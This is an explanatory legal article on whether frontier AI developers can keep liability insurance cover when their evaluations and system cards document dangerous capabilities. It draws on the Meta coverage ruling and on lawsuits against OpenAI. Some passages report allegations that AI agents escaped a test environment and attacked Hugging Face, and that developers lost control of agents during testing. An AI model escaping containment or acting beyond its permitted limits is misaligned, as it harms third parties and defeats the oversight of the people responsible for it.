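# Can AI developers insure against harm from dangerous capabilities they already know about?

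## How liability insurance works and why it needs uncertainty

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to other people. A business buys a policy, usually for a year at a time. If someone sues the business over an injury, the insurer pays for the business's lawyers, and if the business loses or settles, the insurer pays the compensation up to an agreed limit. The arrangement depends on neither side knowing, when they sign, whether a particular loss will happen. Courts have long refused to make insurers pay for losses that the policyholder already knew about or set out to cause.

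That refusal is a problem for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish much of what they find. If a criminal later uses a model to cause the kind of harm the tests pointed to, the insurer may argue that the harm was no accident, or that the developer expected it. No published court decision appears to settle that argument for a documented AI capability, so the answer has to come from rules that courts developed for chemical makers, builders, trucking firms and, most recently, social media companies.

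### What the insurer promises

Liability insurance covers the insured's legal obligation to pay somebody else. It involves the insurer, the insured (the company that bought the policy, usually along with its directors and employees) and a third party, outside the contract, who is injured and sues. Fire insurance on a warehouse is simpler because the owner who bought the policy also bears the loss.

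In the United States, the standard liability policy for businesses is commercial general liability. Many insurers use or adapt a form called CG 00 01, drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model policy wording. According to the trade site InsuranceXDate, the main part of the form, Coverage A, applies to bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B applies to wrongs such as defamation and publishing private information, and Coverage C pays small medical bills regardless of fault. Coverage A does not apply to purely financial losses, and a standard exclusion deals with electronic data. Victims' claims would therefore be the right type for Coverage A if a model helped someone poison a water supply, but mostly not if it helped a thief empty bank accounts. Even for physical injury, it is unclear which type of policy covers harm caused by AI. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer quoted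 by Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, asked whether bodily injury caused by an AI program falls under general liability or cyber insurance, and thought some cases fit neither.

Under the usual "occurrence" form of liability insurance, the insurer that sold the policy for the year of the injury pays, even if the lawsuit comes much later. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, describes it as a common misperception that the date of the careless act decides which policy applies. A claims-made policy, common for professional and technology errors, goes by the date of the claim instead. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, the model contributes to an injury in 2028 and the victim sues in 2030. The claim would fall under the developer's 2028 policy if that was an occurrence policy, or under its 2030 policy if that was a claims-made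 policy. The difference matters for a developer that keeps studying its model, because it will know more about the model in 2030 than it did in 2028. Claims-made insurers often add a prior-knowledge exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from facts that the insured knew before the policy began.

Large companies buy liability cover in layers. A primary insurer pays first, up to its limit, and each excess insurer pays once the layer below it is used up. An umbrella policy is an excess policy that may also cover some things the primary policy leaves out. If a manufacturer has $1 million of primary cover, $10 million of excess cover above that and another $25 million on top, a $20 million judgment costs the primary insurer $1 million, the next insurer $10 million and the top insurer $9 million. Excess policies commonly copy the primary policy's terms, so one ruling that the harm was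 not an accident can eliminate cover in every layer.

Companies accumulate more of these stacks of policies over the years. *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), a case in the Delaware Superior Court, concerned who should pay to defend Facebook's parent company, Meta. Hartford had sold primary cover for 2004 to 2007. Federal, part of the Chubb group, had sold primary and umbrella cover from 2007 to 2016, and two Westchester companies had sold excess cover for 2009 to 2016. At least 17 other insurers were in the same lawsuit.

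### The duty to defend and the duty to indemnify

The insurer makes two promises, and courts judge them separately. Under the duty to defend, it pays for the insured's lawyers, and whether it must do so depends mainly on what the lawsuit alleges. Under the duty to indemnify, it pays the judgment or settlement, and that depends on the facts as they turn out. For example:

A customer sues a shopkeeper, alleging that he carelessly knocked her off a ladder. The trial shows that he pushed her to hurt her, so his insurer had to provide him a lawyer but doesn't have to pay any of the judgment.

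The duty to defend is easier to trigger than the duty to indemnify. Under the standard form, defence costs come on top of the policy limit, so an insurer with a $1 million limit may spend several times that on lawyers. An insurer that doubts it owes anything will often defend "under a reservation of rights", which means it pays for the defence but keeps the right to deny cover later. In California, it can then try to recover what it spent if a court finds that it never owed a defence.

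The Meta dispute shows that a policyholder can lose even this easier promise, the duty to defend, early in a case. Meta faced roughly 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states, all alleging that its platforms harmed young users. The insurers asked for a ruling on the duty to defend alone and won in February 2026, because the court read the complaints as describing only deliberate design choices. In a later order, the Delaware Superior Court stressed that it had ruled on what the complaints alleged, not on Meta's ultimate liability. Meta therefore lost its defence funding before anyone had proved anything against it. For an AI developer, defence funding may likewise depend heavily on how a victim's lawyer words the complaint.

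### Why the loss has to be a matter of chance

Nearly everyone agrees that insurance requires chance, which lawyers call *fortuity*, but, as Scheuermann (2017) observes, they disagree about what it means. The 1932 Restatement of Contracts, a scholarly summary of US contract law quoted in *Chapter 8 Fortuity*, treats an event as fortuitous if it depends on chance "so far as the parties to the contract are aware". New York's insurance statute, quoted by the insurance blogger Zalma, instead defines a fortuitous event as one "to a substantial extent beyond the control of either party". The Restatement's focus on knowledge counts against an AI developer, which knows a great deal about what its model could do, while New York's focus on control favors the developer, which has little control over what a stranger does with the model.

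One reason for the rule is that premiums based on average risk don't cover known losses. Imagine 1,000 firms, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million loss this year. The insurer should expect one loss, so it can charge each firm $10,000 plus expenses. Now suppose one firm knows its loss is coming. A fair premium for that firm would be the full $10 million plus expenses, so it would gain nothing by buying the policy. If the firm keeps quiet and pays $10,000, the insurer collects $10 million and should expect to pay out about $20 million. The other 999 firms make up the difference through higher premiums, or the insurer becomes insolvent.

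The other reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance that paid homeowners for burning down their own houses would give them a motive to do it. Scholars disagree about how much of the law moral hazard explains. Pantin (2023), in *What Can't Be Insured*, traces the bar on recovering for one's own misbehaviour to the early eighteenth century and argues that theories based on moral hazard or victim compensation do not describe current law. Knutsen and Stempel (2022), in *Insuring Fortuity—and Intent*, doubt that the threat of losing cover changes behaviour much, "especially in the heat of the moment". They add that denying cover often leaves the victim with nobody able to pay.

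Their doubt that losing cover deters people is persuasive for someone in a bar fight. It is weaker for a company that spends weeks deciding whether to release a product, with advice from lawyers and a risk manager, since such a company ought to be deterred if anyone is.

### A known risk is not a known loss

Drivers can insure against crashes even though they know cars crash, but they cannot buy cover for a crash that has already happened. IRMI gives the traditional version of this rule, that nobody may buy "fire insurance on a burning building". A building that could burn can be insured at a price, even if it is full of paint thinner.

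Knutsen and Stempel give the example of a trucking company, which "knows" that its vehicles will have some collisions however good its safety programme is. With a big enough fleet, it is almost certain to have at least one a year. Insurers still cover these collisions because nobody knows which truck will crash, when, or how bad the crash will be. Knutsen and Stempel argue that uncertainty about whether a loss will happen, when it will happen, or how large it will be can each be enough to make the loss insurable. In their view, a loss becomes uninsurable only when the insured's behaviour turns it from a chance into a certainty.

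An AI developer's best argument is that a model with hundreds of millions of users resembles a very large truck fleet. The developer may be nearly sure that somebody will misuse the model but not know who or how. Later disputes will probably centre on this argument. But truck insurers have decades of collision records and can price the risk closely, whereas Bentz told Andrews that insurers have little claims history for AI. An insurer needs uncertainty about the single loss and also a fair idea of how often such losses happen. A developer can therefore meet the legal requirement for uncertainty and still fail to find an insurer, because the frequency of losses is too hard to estimate.

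### The words in the policy

The standard liability insurance form defines an "occurrence" as "an accident, including continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same ...". It does not define "accident", so courts have had to decide what the word means.

Under the known-injury condition, a policy covers injury or damage only if certain people did not know before the policy period that it "had occurred, in whole or in part". According to IRMI, these people include a corporation's executive officers, directors and stockholders, and any employee with authority to give or receive notice of a claim. A safety researcher who runs a worrying test is probably not on that list, though the executives who read the results are. The condition also concerns only knowledge that injury has already happened, not knowledge that a product could injure someone.

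The expected-or-intended exclusion removes cover for injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

These words come from the April 2013 edition, which insurers still use. ISO's revision, dated December 2025, applies from April 1, 2027 in most states, according to a list of ISO notices published by PropertyCasualty360 (2025). California and New York are not on the list. Insurers can adopt the new edition later or write their own wording, so a developer has to check the edition printed on its policy.

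### The order of the tests and who has to prove what

A court or claims lawyer can take the questions in roughly this order.

| Question | Source of the rule | Who usually has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an accident cause the injury, within the policy period? | The insurer's basic promise | The insured |
| Did the insured already know of the loss when it bought the policy? | The known-injury condition, and the known-loss rule in state law | Disputed; often the insurer |
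| Did the insured expect or intend the injury? | The expected-or-intended exclusion | The insurer |
| Did the insured mislead the insurer, or hold back facts? | The application, the prior-knowledge exclusion and the law of rescission (cancelling a policy from its start) | The insurer |
| Does an AI exclusion apply? | An added policy term | The insurer |

An insurer can defeat coverage by winning on any one of these points. In the Meta case, the court decided the accident question and did not reach the insurers' other arguments. Courts need not consider the points in this order, and an insurer that succeeds in rescinding the policy does not need the other arguments.

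Who bears the burden of proof depends on where the wording appears in the policy. The insured must show that its claim falls within the insurer's basic promise of coverage, and the insurer must prove that any exclusion applies. Older American forms put "neither expected nor intended" in the definition of occurrence, so the insured had to prove that the damage was neither. ISO moved the idea into an exclusion in 1986, which generally shifted the burden to the insurer. In Canada, the Supreme Court has required the insured to prove that the damage was neither expected nor intended, as a passage quoted by the law firm JSS Barristers (2022) shows. The burden is less clear for known losses. Courts tend to treat the general known-loss rule as a defence that the insurer must prove, but the known-injury condition is part of the basic promise, so an insurer can argue that the insured bears the burden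 there.

Abraham (2001), in *Peril and Fortuity in Property and Liability Insurance*, argues that where a policy's own terms deal with fortuity, courts should apply those terms and be wary of any separate, unwritten rule. That helps a developer, because the written condition is about known injury and an unwritten rule might bar coverage more broadly.

Meta lost on the duty to defend even though the standard favours the insured. Under the California law that the Delaware court applied, the insured only has to show that cover is possible, and the insurer must rule that possibility out.

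### Which state's law applies

State law governs nearly all liability insurance in the United States, and states interpret identical policy wording differently. GDHM's *CGL Coverage of Construction Defects* (2016) describes a "marked split of authority" over the same standard language in construction cases. California courts generally find no accident when the insured acted deliberately, unless an unforeseen, independent event then caused the harm. Courts in some other states ask whether the insured expected the injury, so a claim that isn't covered in California could be covered there.

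Companies choose where to litigate with this in mind. Meta's insurers sued first, in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated. Meta then filed its own case in a California court, "protectively" in its words, in case the Delaware judge chose Delaware law. The two sides eventually agreed that California law governed the meaning of "accident", and Meta lost under it. They also fought over whether the insurance case should wait until the injury suits were over. California requires a pause if the two cases depend on the same disputed facts, while Delaware leaves it up to the judge. The court found that Meta's request for a pause failed under either state's rule.

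### Pre-release evaluations and system cards

A pre-release evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run by the developer or an outside group before the public gets access. Some evaluations measure ordinary skills such as coding, but the ones that matter to an insurer test for dangerous skills. Testers might ask a model for help making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. They may run the same test with the model's safeguards on and off, because a model may be able to do much more than an ordinary user can get it to do. The developer then publishes a system card, a report released with the model that gives evaluation results and describes the safeguards. In older industries, such as asbestos, lawyers often had to search a company's internal files to show what it knew about a hazard. A system card makes public much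 of what the developer knows about a model's dangers, with a date, usually before anyone has been hurt.

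## Setting out what the developer knew before release

A system card contains only part of what a developer knows. The rest is in test logs, release memos, messages to executives, complaints from early users and records of closed accounts. After a serious injury, the victim's lawyers and the insurer's lawyers will both try to obtain these records. Someone then has to establish, for each item, who knew what, when they learned it and how sure they were.

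Whether a developer is covered can depend solely on when it learned of a danger. The known-injury condition depends on what certain people knew before the policy began. The expected-or-intended exclusion generally depends on what the insured expected when it acted, and for a developer the relevant act will usually be releasing the model. A developer that learns something alarming after buying the policy but before releasing the model may therefore satisfy the known-injury condition but lose coverage under the exclusion.

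### Five levels of knowledge

"The company knew" can mean very different things. Florida sued OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT chatbot, in June 2026. According to the headline of Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI knew, but according to the article's opening sentence, it claims that OpenAI "should've known". The second claim is much weaker. A company that should have known about a danger failed to find out what a careful company would have found. That is ordinary carelessness, which is mainly what liability insurance is for. Actual knowledge is what usually threatens cover, and it comes in at least five levels.

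| Level | What the company has | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| General hazard | Warnings that products of this kind can hurt people | Whether this product can do it |
| Measured capability | Test results for a particular model | Whether anyone will use it that way and succeed |
| Estimated chance | A figure or phrase for how likely harm is | Who will suffer it and when, and whether the estimate is right |
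| Reported harm | Reports of injuries that have already happened | Whether the product caused them, and whether there will be more |
| Warning about one user | Signs that a particular person may hurt somebody | Whether that person will act |

The order is not a ranking. A developer may be nearly certain from an estimate that thirty people will be injured without knowing who, whereas a warning that identifies a potential attacker may not be followed by any harm.

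Part of Florida's case is about general hazard. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring experts who warned that ChatGPT could facilitate suicide and "deadly rampages", according to Courthouse News' *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI*. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made a similar point when she announced her own suit in October, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). An insurer would want to cite that quotation, but the head of a car company could truthfully say the same about cars, and car companies buy liability insurance.

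Developers' own documents are the best evidence of measured capability, but they are often more tentative than their labels suggest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies recorded only that they could not rule out a danger, so an insurer's lawyer who quoted just the word "High" would overstate what OpenAI knew.

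California makes stronger claims about capability in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI's models can find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". It makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

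Developers and their staff usually describe risks in words, not numbers. In an October 2025 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk that its model would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes to be very low but not negligible. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%. A number is harder to misrepresent, but both sides can use it. If staff write down 0.5%, the developer can show that it thought the event unlikely, and the insurer can show that the developer considered the event and released the model anyway.

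Reports of actual harm have accumulated quickly at OpenAI. According to Opsahl, Iowa's court filing cites two earlier suits by parents, one alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide and the other that it told their son a fatal combination of drugs was safe. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman, the chief executive, about the July intrusion. That letter would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that its leaders hadn't heard of the problem by the time it next renewed its insurance.

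A report of harm can be wrong about whether the harm happened or what caused it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026) describes a North Carolina man's allegation that his wife used ChatGPT to plan his murder. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI knows about his claim, but nobody has established that she poisoned him or that the chatbot contributed.

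The most detailed public allegations about a warning over one user come from the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the plaintiffs, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. They say an internal safety team reviewed the account and recommended passing the chat logs to the police. They allege that company leaders overruled the team in June 2025 and closed the account instead, and that the suspect opened another. The plaintiffs call the leaders' choice a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone.

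OpenAI disputes some of these allegations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. Altman has publicly apologised for the failure to report the user's account to the police, so that failure is hardly in dispute. It is still unclear how likely the reviewers thought an attack was and what the leaders read before they decided. Even if every allegation is true, the company knew in June 2025 that one person might carry out an attack, and nobody had yet been injured.

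Warnings like this will become more common as developers monitor users more closely. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) mentions a feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2026. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if its software and trained reviewers identify the user as being at serious risk of self-harm. The feature may well save lives. It also means employees will regularly assess how much danger individual users are in, and a careful company will keep dated notes of their decisions.

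The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 combine several of these levels. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as signs that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers, and they argue that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. They also accuse the company of failing to disclose "known risks" adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A "known risk" could mean an expert's general worry, a failed safety test or a teenager's death, and an insurer that wants to rely on the phrase has to find out which the states mean. OpenAI responds that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Levy's *Eight states sue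 OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

Plaintiffs have good reason to plead knowledge as strongly as they can, since a jury that believes a company knew of the danger may award more. But if a complaint describes only deliberate choices, the insurer may not have to pay, just as Meta's insurers did not have to pay its defence costs, and the victims would then depend on the developer's own money. That could matter a great deal if the developer is small, though it may not matter much with a company of OpenAI's size.

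### An invented developer and its three findings

Because the facts of real cases are incomplete and disputed, the example here is an invented frontier developer called Larkfield. Its general liability policy, on the 2013 standard form, and the excess policies above it began on January 1, 2027, and together pay up to $300 million. From August to November 2026, Larkfield offered a new model to 60 million users in only a few countries. It released the model everywhere later in January 2027 and now has 300 million users. By the end of December 2026, the company had recorded three findings.

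Finding A is that the model can attack computer networks. With the safeguards in place, staff estimate a 0.5% chance each year that misuse would cause a loss above $500 million. The standard form does not cover purely financial losses, so we assume the attack would damage hospital equipment and injure patients. Over ten years, Larkfield's chance of at least one such loss is a little under 5%, and each would exceed the insurance by at least $200 million. The insurers' expected share is $1.5 million a year (0.5% of $300 million), so an insurer that trusted the estimate could price the risk.

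Finding B is that one user in ten million will suffer a serious injury each year, for example from dangerous medical advice. With 300 million users, that is an average of 30 injuries a year. Nobody can say who will be injured, but if injuries happen independently, the chance of a year with none is less than one in ten trillion by the standard formula for rare events.

Finding C is that two users suffered serious injuries during the limited release. Larkfield's risk manager, who handles its insurance claims, received reports of both cases in November 2026, before the policies began.

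Finding B is based on Finding C. Sixty million users over four months make 20 million user-years, so two injuries is a rate of one per ten million users a year. But two injuries are very little evidence. By the usual statistical methods, the true number of injuries a year among 300 million users could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 108, and it could be higher if some injured users never complained. The uncertainty is mostly about how many people will get hurt, because even at the bottom of that range, the chance of a year without any injury would be less than 3%.

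Larkfield has no warning about a particular user. If its staff had flagged an account in December 2026 and the account's owner had attacked a hospital network the following March, the flag would be another fact for a court to consider, but Finding A would still not be a prediction of that attack.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, sets out the usual American rule that a company has notice of a fact if an employee knows it, or has reason to know it, and the fact is material to that employee's duties. Lawyers call this imputation. It has exceptions, chiefly when the employee is acting against the company's interests or owes somebody else a duty to keep the fact secret.

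Under that rule, a Larkfield evaluator's test results count as Larkfield's knowledge even if the evaluator never tells an executive, because testing models is the evaluator's job. What an accountant overhears about the results at lunch doesn't count in the same way. In the Tumbler Ridge dispute, the plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision about calling the police, and Kwon says that Lehane had no part in the original decision. Who is right may hardly matter for imputation. If a safety team reviewed the account, as the plaintiffs allege, that was the team's job, and what it learned would normally count as OpenAI's knowledge.

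An insurance policy can narrow the rule, as the known-injury condition does by listing the people whose knowledge matters. Larkfield's risk manager is on that list as someone who receives notice of claims, so Finding C counts. If the two reports had stayed with a junior support worker, Larkfield would have had a reasonable argument that it did not know of the injuries in the sense the policy requires.

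The expected-or-intended exclusion has no such list. It refers to "the standpoint of the insured", and when the insured is a company, a court has to decide whose standpoint that is. An insurer will argue for the ordinary rule, which counts what the evaluation team knew. A developer will argue that only the standpoint of the people who decided to release the model counts. That seems to be the better reading, because the exclusion concerns the insured's state of mind when it acted, and an evaluator with no say in the release did not act. The argument does not help Larkfield, because its executives read Findings A and B in a memo before they approved the release.

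What each executive knew can also matter. The shooting victims have sued Altman personally, and so has Florida, in its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The standard form insures a company's officers for their work as officers and applies separately to each insured who is sued, so one executive may still be covered despite facts that only another executive knew.

A developer's knowledge is sometimes split between employees who never talk. One knows that the model can disable a certain kind of hospital pump, and another knows that a user keeps asking about that pump. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to establish a company's guilty knowledge that way. Neither was an insurance case, but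 Larkfield's insurer would cite the first and Larkfield the second.

Outside testers are usually independent firms, so whether their knowledge counts as the developer's before they report it depends on how far they act for the developer and under its control. This mostly stops mattering once a report arrives, because the employee who receives it knows what is in it. A developer can't avoid the knowledge by leaving the report unopened, because the rule also covers what an employee has reason to know.

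It is harder to establish what a company knew when only its software had detected the problem. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge account before any person looked at it. The law of agency deals with people, and a program is not an employee with duties. A court might still find that the staff responsible for reading the flags had reason to know what was in them. As developers hand more testing and monitoring to AI, a growing share of their records will be results that no human has read, and courts have little precedent for deciding whether the company knew them.

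### Misreading the record

The most common error is to read "could" as "would". Finding A begins with a capability, but several more things have to happen before anyone suffers a loss. Suppose Larkfield's staff reached their figure by expecting 20 serious attempts a year to use the model for a major attack. They thought one attempt in 20 would get past the safeguards, one in 20 of those would break into an important target, and one break-in in ten would cause a loss above $500 million. Multiplying these gives 0.005 such losses a year, or about a 0.5% chance of one in a given year. An insurer who says that Larkfield "knew its model would attack hospitals" is treating every one of those steps as certain. Larkfield's lawyers can make the opposite mistake with Finding B if they say only that each user could suffer an injury, because the company's own figures predict that about 30 users would.

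Treating a result obtained without safeguards as a result for the released product raises the estimate in the same calculation from 0.5% a year to about 10%, because every attempt then gets through to the next stage. The higher figure is right only if someone steals the model or the harm comes from the laboratory itself. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and the attack on Hugging Face came from that setting. A developer should also test the safeguards on the finished product, because the one-in-20 figure is only a guess until somebody has tried to get past them.

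Hindsight is harder to guard against, because it affects honest people as well as partisan ones. In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California called it "entirely foreseeable", a phrase that Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, also highlights. The state may be right, since it also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Unlike the general claim that the attack was foreseeable, that allegation can be checked against dated logs.

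The danger of hindsight is greatest with warnings about individual users. If reviewers flag 2,000 accounts in a year for possible violence and one of those users later kills somebody, that user's file will look like a prediction to people who read it alone. But many of the other 1,999 files were probably just as alarming. To judge what the company knew, a court would need to see a fair sample of those files, which the company may not want to produce.

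A loss can also be good evidence that an earlier estimate was wrong. If a hospital attack hit Larkfield's users in the first month, an outsider would reasonably suspect that the true risk had been well above 0.5%. That matters to whether Larkfield was careless, but its staff still believed the 0.5% figure in December 2026 unless other records show that they didn't.

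## Deciding whether the harm was an accident

The standard policy pays only if an "accident" caused the injury, and courts disagree about whether that word refers to the insured's act or its result. Some courts ask whether the insured acted deliberately. Under that test, what a developer knew may hardly matter, and any injury from releasing a model is hard to insure because developers release models deliberately. Other courts ask whether the insured expected anyone to get hurt, in which case the developer's test results matter a great deal.

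### Two meanings of "accident"

In *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security Insurance Co.* (2022), a woman had hired contractors to cut down trees and level land that she wrongly believed was hers. Her neighbour sued, partly for negligence. The California Court of Appeal held that there was no accident, because the contractors had done what she hired them to do. Her mistake about who owned the land made no difference. A contractor dropping a chainsaw on the neighbour's property could have been an accident. A court that looked at the injury rather than the act would have asked whether she expected to damage somebody else's land. She didn't, so she would have had a good case for cover.

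We can call these the act test and the injury test. Taken literally, the act test would rule out coverage for car crashes, because people drive, and often speed, on purpose. In *Merced Mutual Insurance Co. v. Mendez* (1989), a California appeal court dealt with this by considering the collision separately from the speeding. A driver who deliberately speeds and hits another car did not mean to hit it, so the crash is still an accident.

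California courts therefore apply the act test in two steps. They first ask whether the insured's conduct was strictly deliberate and, if it was, whether some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" produced the damage. An AI developer's conduct will usually be strictly deliberate, so its cover will usually depend on the second step.

### Why Meta lost

Meta's insurers argued that Meta had designed its platforms deliberately, and the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, agreed that this was enough to rule out an accident. The insurers did not need to show that Meta wanted to hurt children. The families suing Meta were seeking compensation for addiction, depression and self-harm, and the school districts, local governments and states wanted to recover the money they had spent responding to a crisis in young people's mental health.

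At the first step, Meta pointed out that each group of plaintiffs had made some form of negligence claim. But under California law, a judge looks past the name of a claim to the events behind it. The events here were design decisions, which Meta agreed the plaintiffs described as attempts to maximise engagement. Meta also pointed to allegations that it "should have known" its designs would cause harm, a phrase that in everyday language describes carelessness. Judge Sheldon Rennie took it to mean that Meta's deliberate choices carried a foreseeable risk. To get past this step, Meta needed an allegation that somebody had done something unintentionally, such as letting a chainsaw slip or misprinting an advertisement.

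Rennie acknowledged in a footnote that this reasoning has a difficulty, because California courts treat the insured's subjective intent as irrelevant but also look at what the insured was trying to achieve. Rennie tried to resolve this by separating a company's general purpose, such as selling guns or cutting trees, from its detailed intentions. But a ladder company also has a general purpose, and one of its designers may deliberately choose a cheap rung that later breaks and injures someone. Product liability cover would be worth little if it excluded such injuries. In *Geddes & Smith v. St. Paul-Mercury Indemnity Co.* (1959), which Meta cited, the California Supreme Court treated the failure of defective doors as an accident, even though the supplier had sold them on purpose.

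The most sensible way to reconcile these cases is to ask whether the product failed or worked as designed. The doors failed, while the families say Meta's features worked as designed and hurt children by holding their attention. If courts accept this distinction, it should help a developer whose model gives dangerous medical advice, because nobody designed it to do that.

Meta also relied on claims that it had negligently failed to tell people about the dangers. Rennie treated these as claims about misleading statements, which California courts do not count as accidents even when the speaker was merely careless. Rennie also thought them too closely tied to the design decisions to stand alone. Another footnote records Rennie's impression that a failure to warn could be a separate basis for negligence, but Meta had not argued it separately, and a developer in the same position should do so.

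Finally, Meta cited asbestos litigation in which a California appeal court had distinguished general knowledge that harm was possible from awareness that it was practically certain. Meta said that it had, at most, general knowledge. Rennie did not return to the comparison in the analysis. The distinction matters little under the act test, because a company that intended its acts can lose no matter how unlikely it thought injury was.

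At the second step, Rennie asked whether the injuries were within the foreseeable range of results. One precedent was *State Farm General Insurance Co. v. Frake* (2011), in which a man deliberately struck another in the groin without meaning to cause serious injury. The court called harm "completely foreseeable". The other was *Navigators Specialty Insurance Co. v. Moorefield Construction* (2016), in which a contractor put carpet tiles on a floor despite knowing that vapour might damage them. The contractor had underestimated that risk, but the court still found no accident.

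*Navigators* should worry AI developers more than any other California case on foreseeability, because a developer that records a low estimate of a danger and then suffers the loss will look very much like the contractor in that case.

### A negligence verdict that did not help

In March 2026, a month after the insurance ruling, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in the first of these cases to reach a verdict there. The jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to Risk & Insurance's *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits Raise New Insurance Coverage Challenges* (2026). Meta promised to appeal (Salimbene and Fliegel, *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*, 2026). It also went back to Rennie and argued that the verdict showed its conduct could be accidental.

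In the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), Rennie gave two reasons for refusing to reconsider. First, under California law a company can be liable for negligence without having had an "accident" in the insurance sense. Second, the duty to defend depends on the plaintiffs' allegations and any other facts the insurer knew when the insured handed over the claim, so what a jury later heard was irrelevant.

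Rennie did not decide who pays any judgments, and settling that could require the parties to exchange evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Meta is unlikely to win on that question unless its appeal succeeds, because California courts generally hold that an insurer with no duty to defend has no duty to indemnify.

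The rule about what the insurer knew could help a careful developer. Suppose Larkfield had built a filter to stop its model from helping with attacks on hospitals, and a faulty update switched the filter off. If the victims sued without knowing about the update, their complaint would describe only a deliberate release. Larkfield should send the engineers' report to its insurer along with the claim, so that the insurer knows about the mistake from the start. It can't rely on the victims to discover the update and amend their complaint. Rennie rejected Meta's argument that plaintiffs might add new facts later, and held that a possible amendment counts only if the facts already in the complaint support it.

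A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the families suing Meta had good reason to blame its design instead. But the more plaintiffs blame a website's own choices, the easier it is for its insurer to refuse cover. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, describes the legal theory behind the ruling as spreading well beyond one company. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* that general liability policies typically cover the kinds of harm alleged against Meta, and that insurers often write their other policies to avoid overlapping with them. If a court finds that the harm was not an accident, a software company may therefore have no other policy to turn to.

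### The opioid and gun cases

Rennie relied on three earlier decisions under California law, all about companies whose products reached the victims through other people's choices.

In *Travelers Property Casualty Co. of America v. Actavis* (2017), local governments accused drug companies of a "highly deceptive marketing campaign" to sell more opioid painkillers. The California Court of Appeal held that such a campaign could not be an accident. Doctors had to prescribe the drugs before anyone became addicted, but the court did not regard their prescribing, or even misprescribing, as an independent or unforeseen event.

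In *AIU Insurance Co. v. McKesson Corp.* (2024), McKesson, a distributor, argued that doctors, pharmacists and users had caused the addiction more directly than it had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called their actions "functionally inevitable and entirely foreseeable results" of McKesson's methods.

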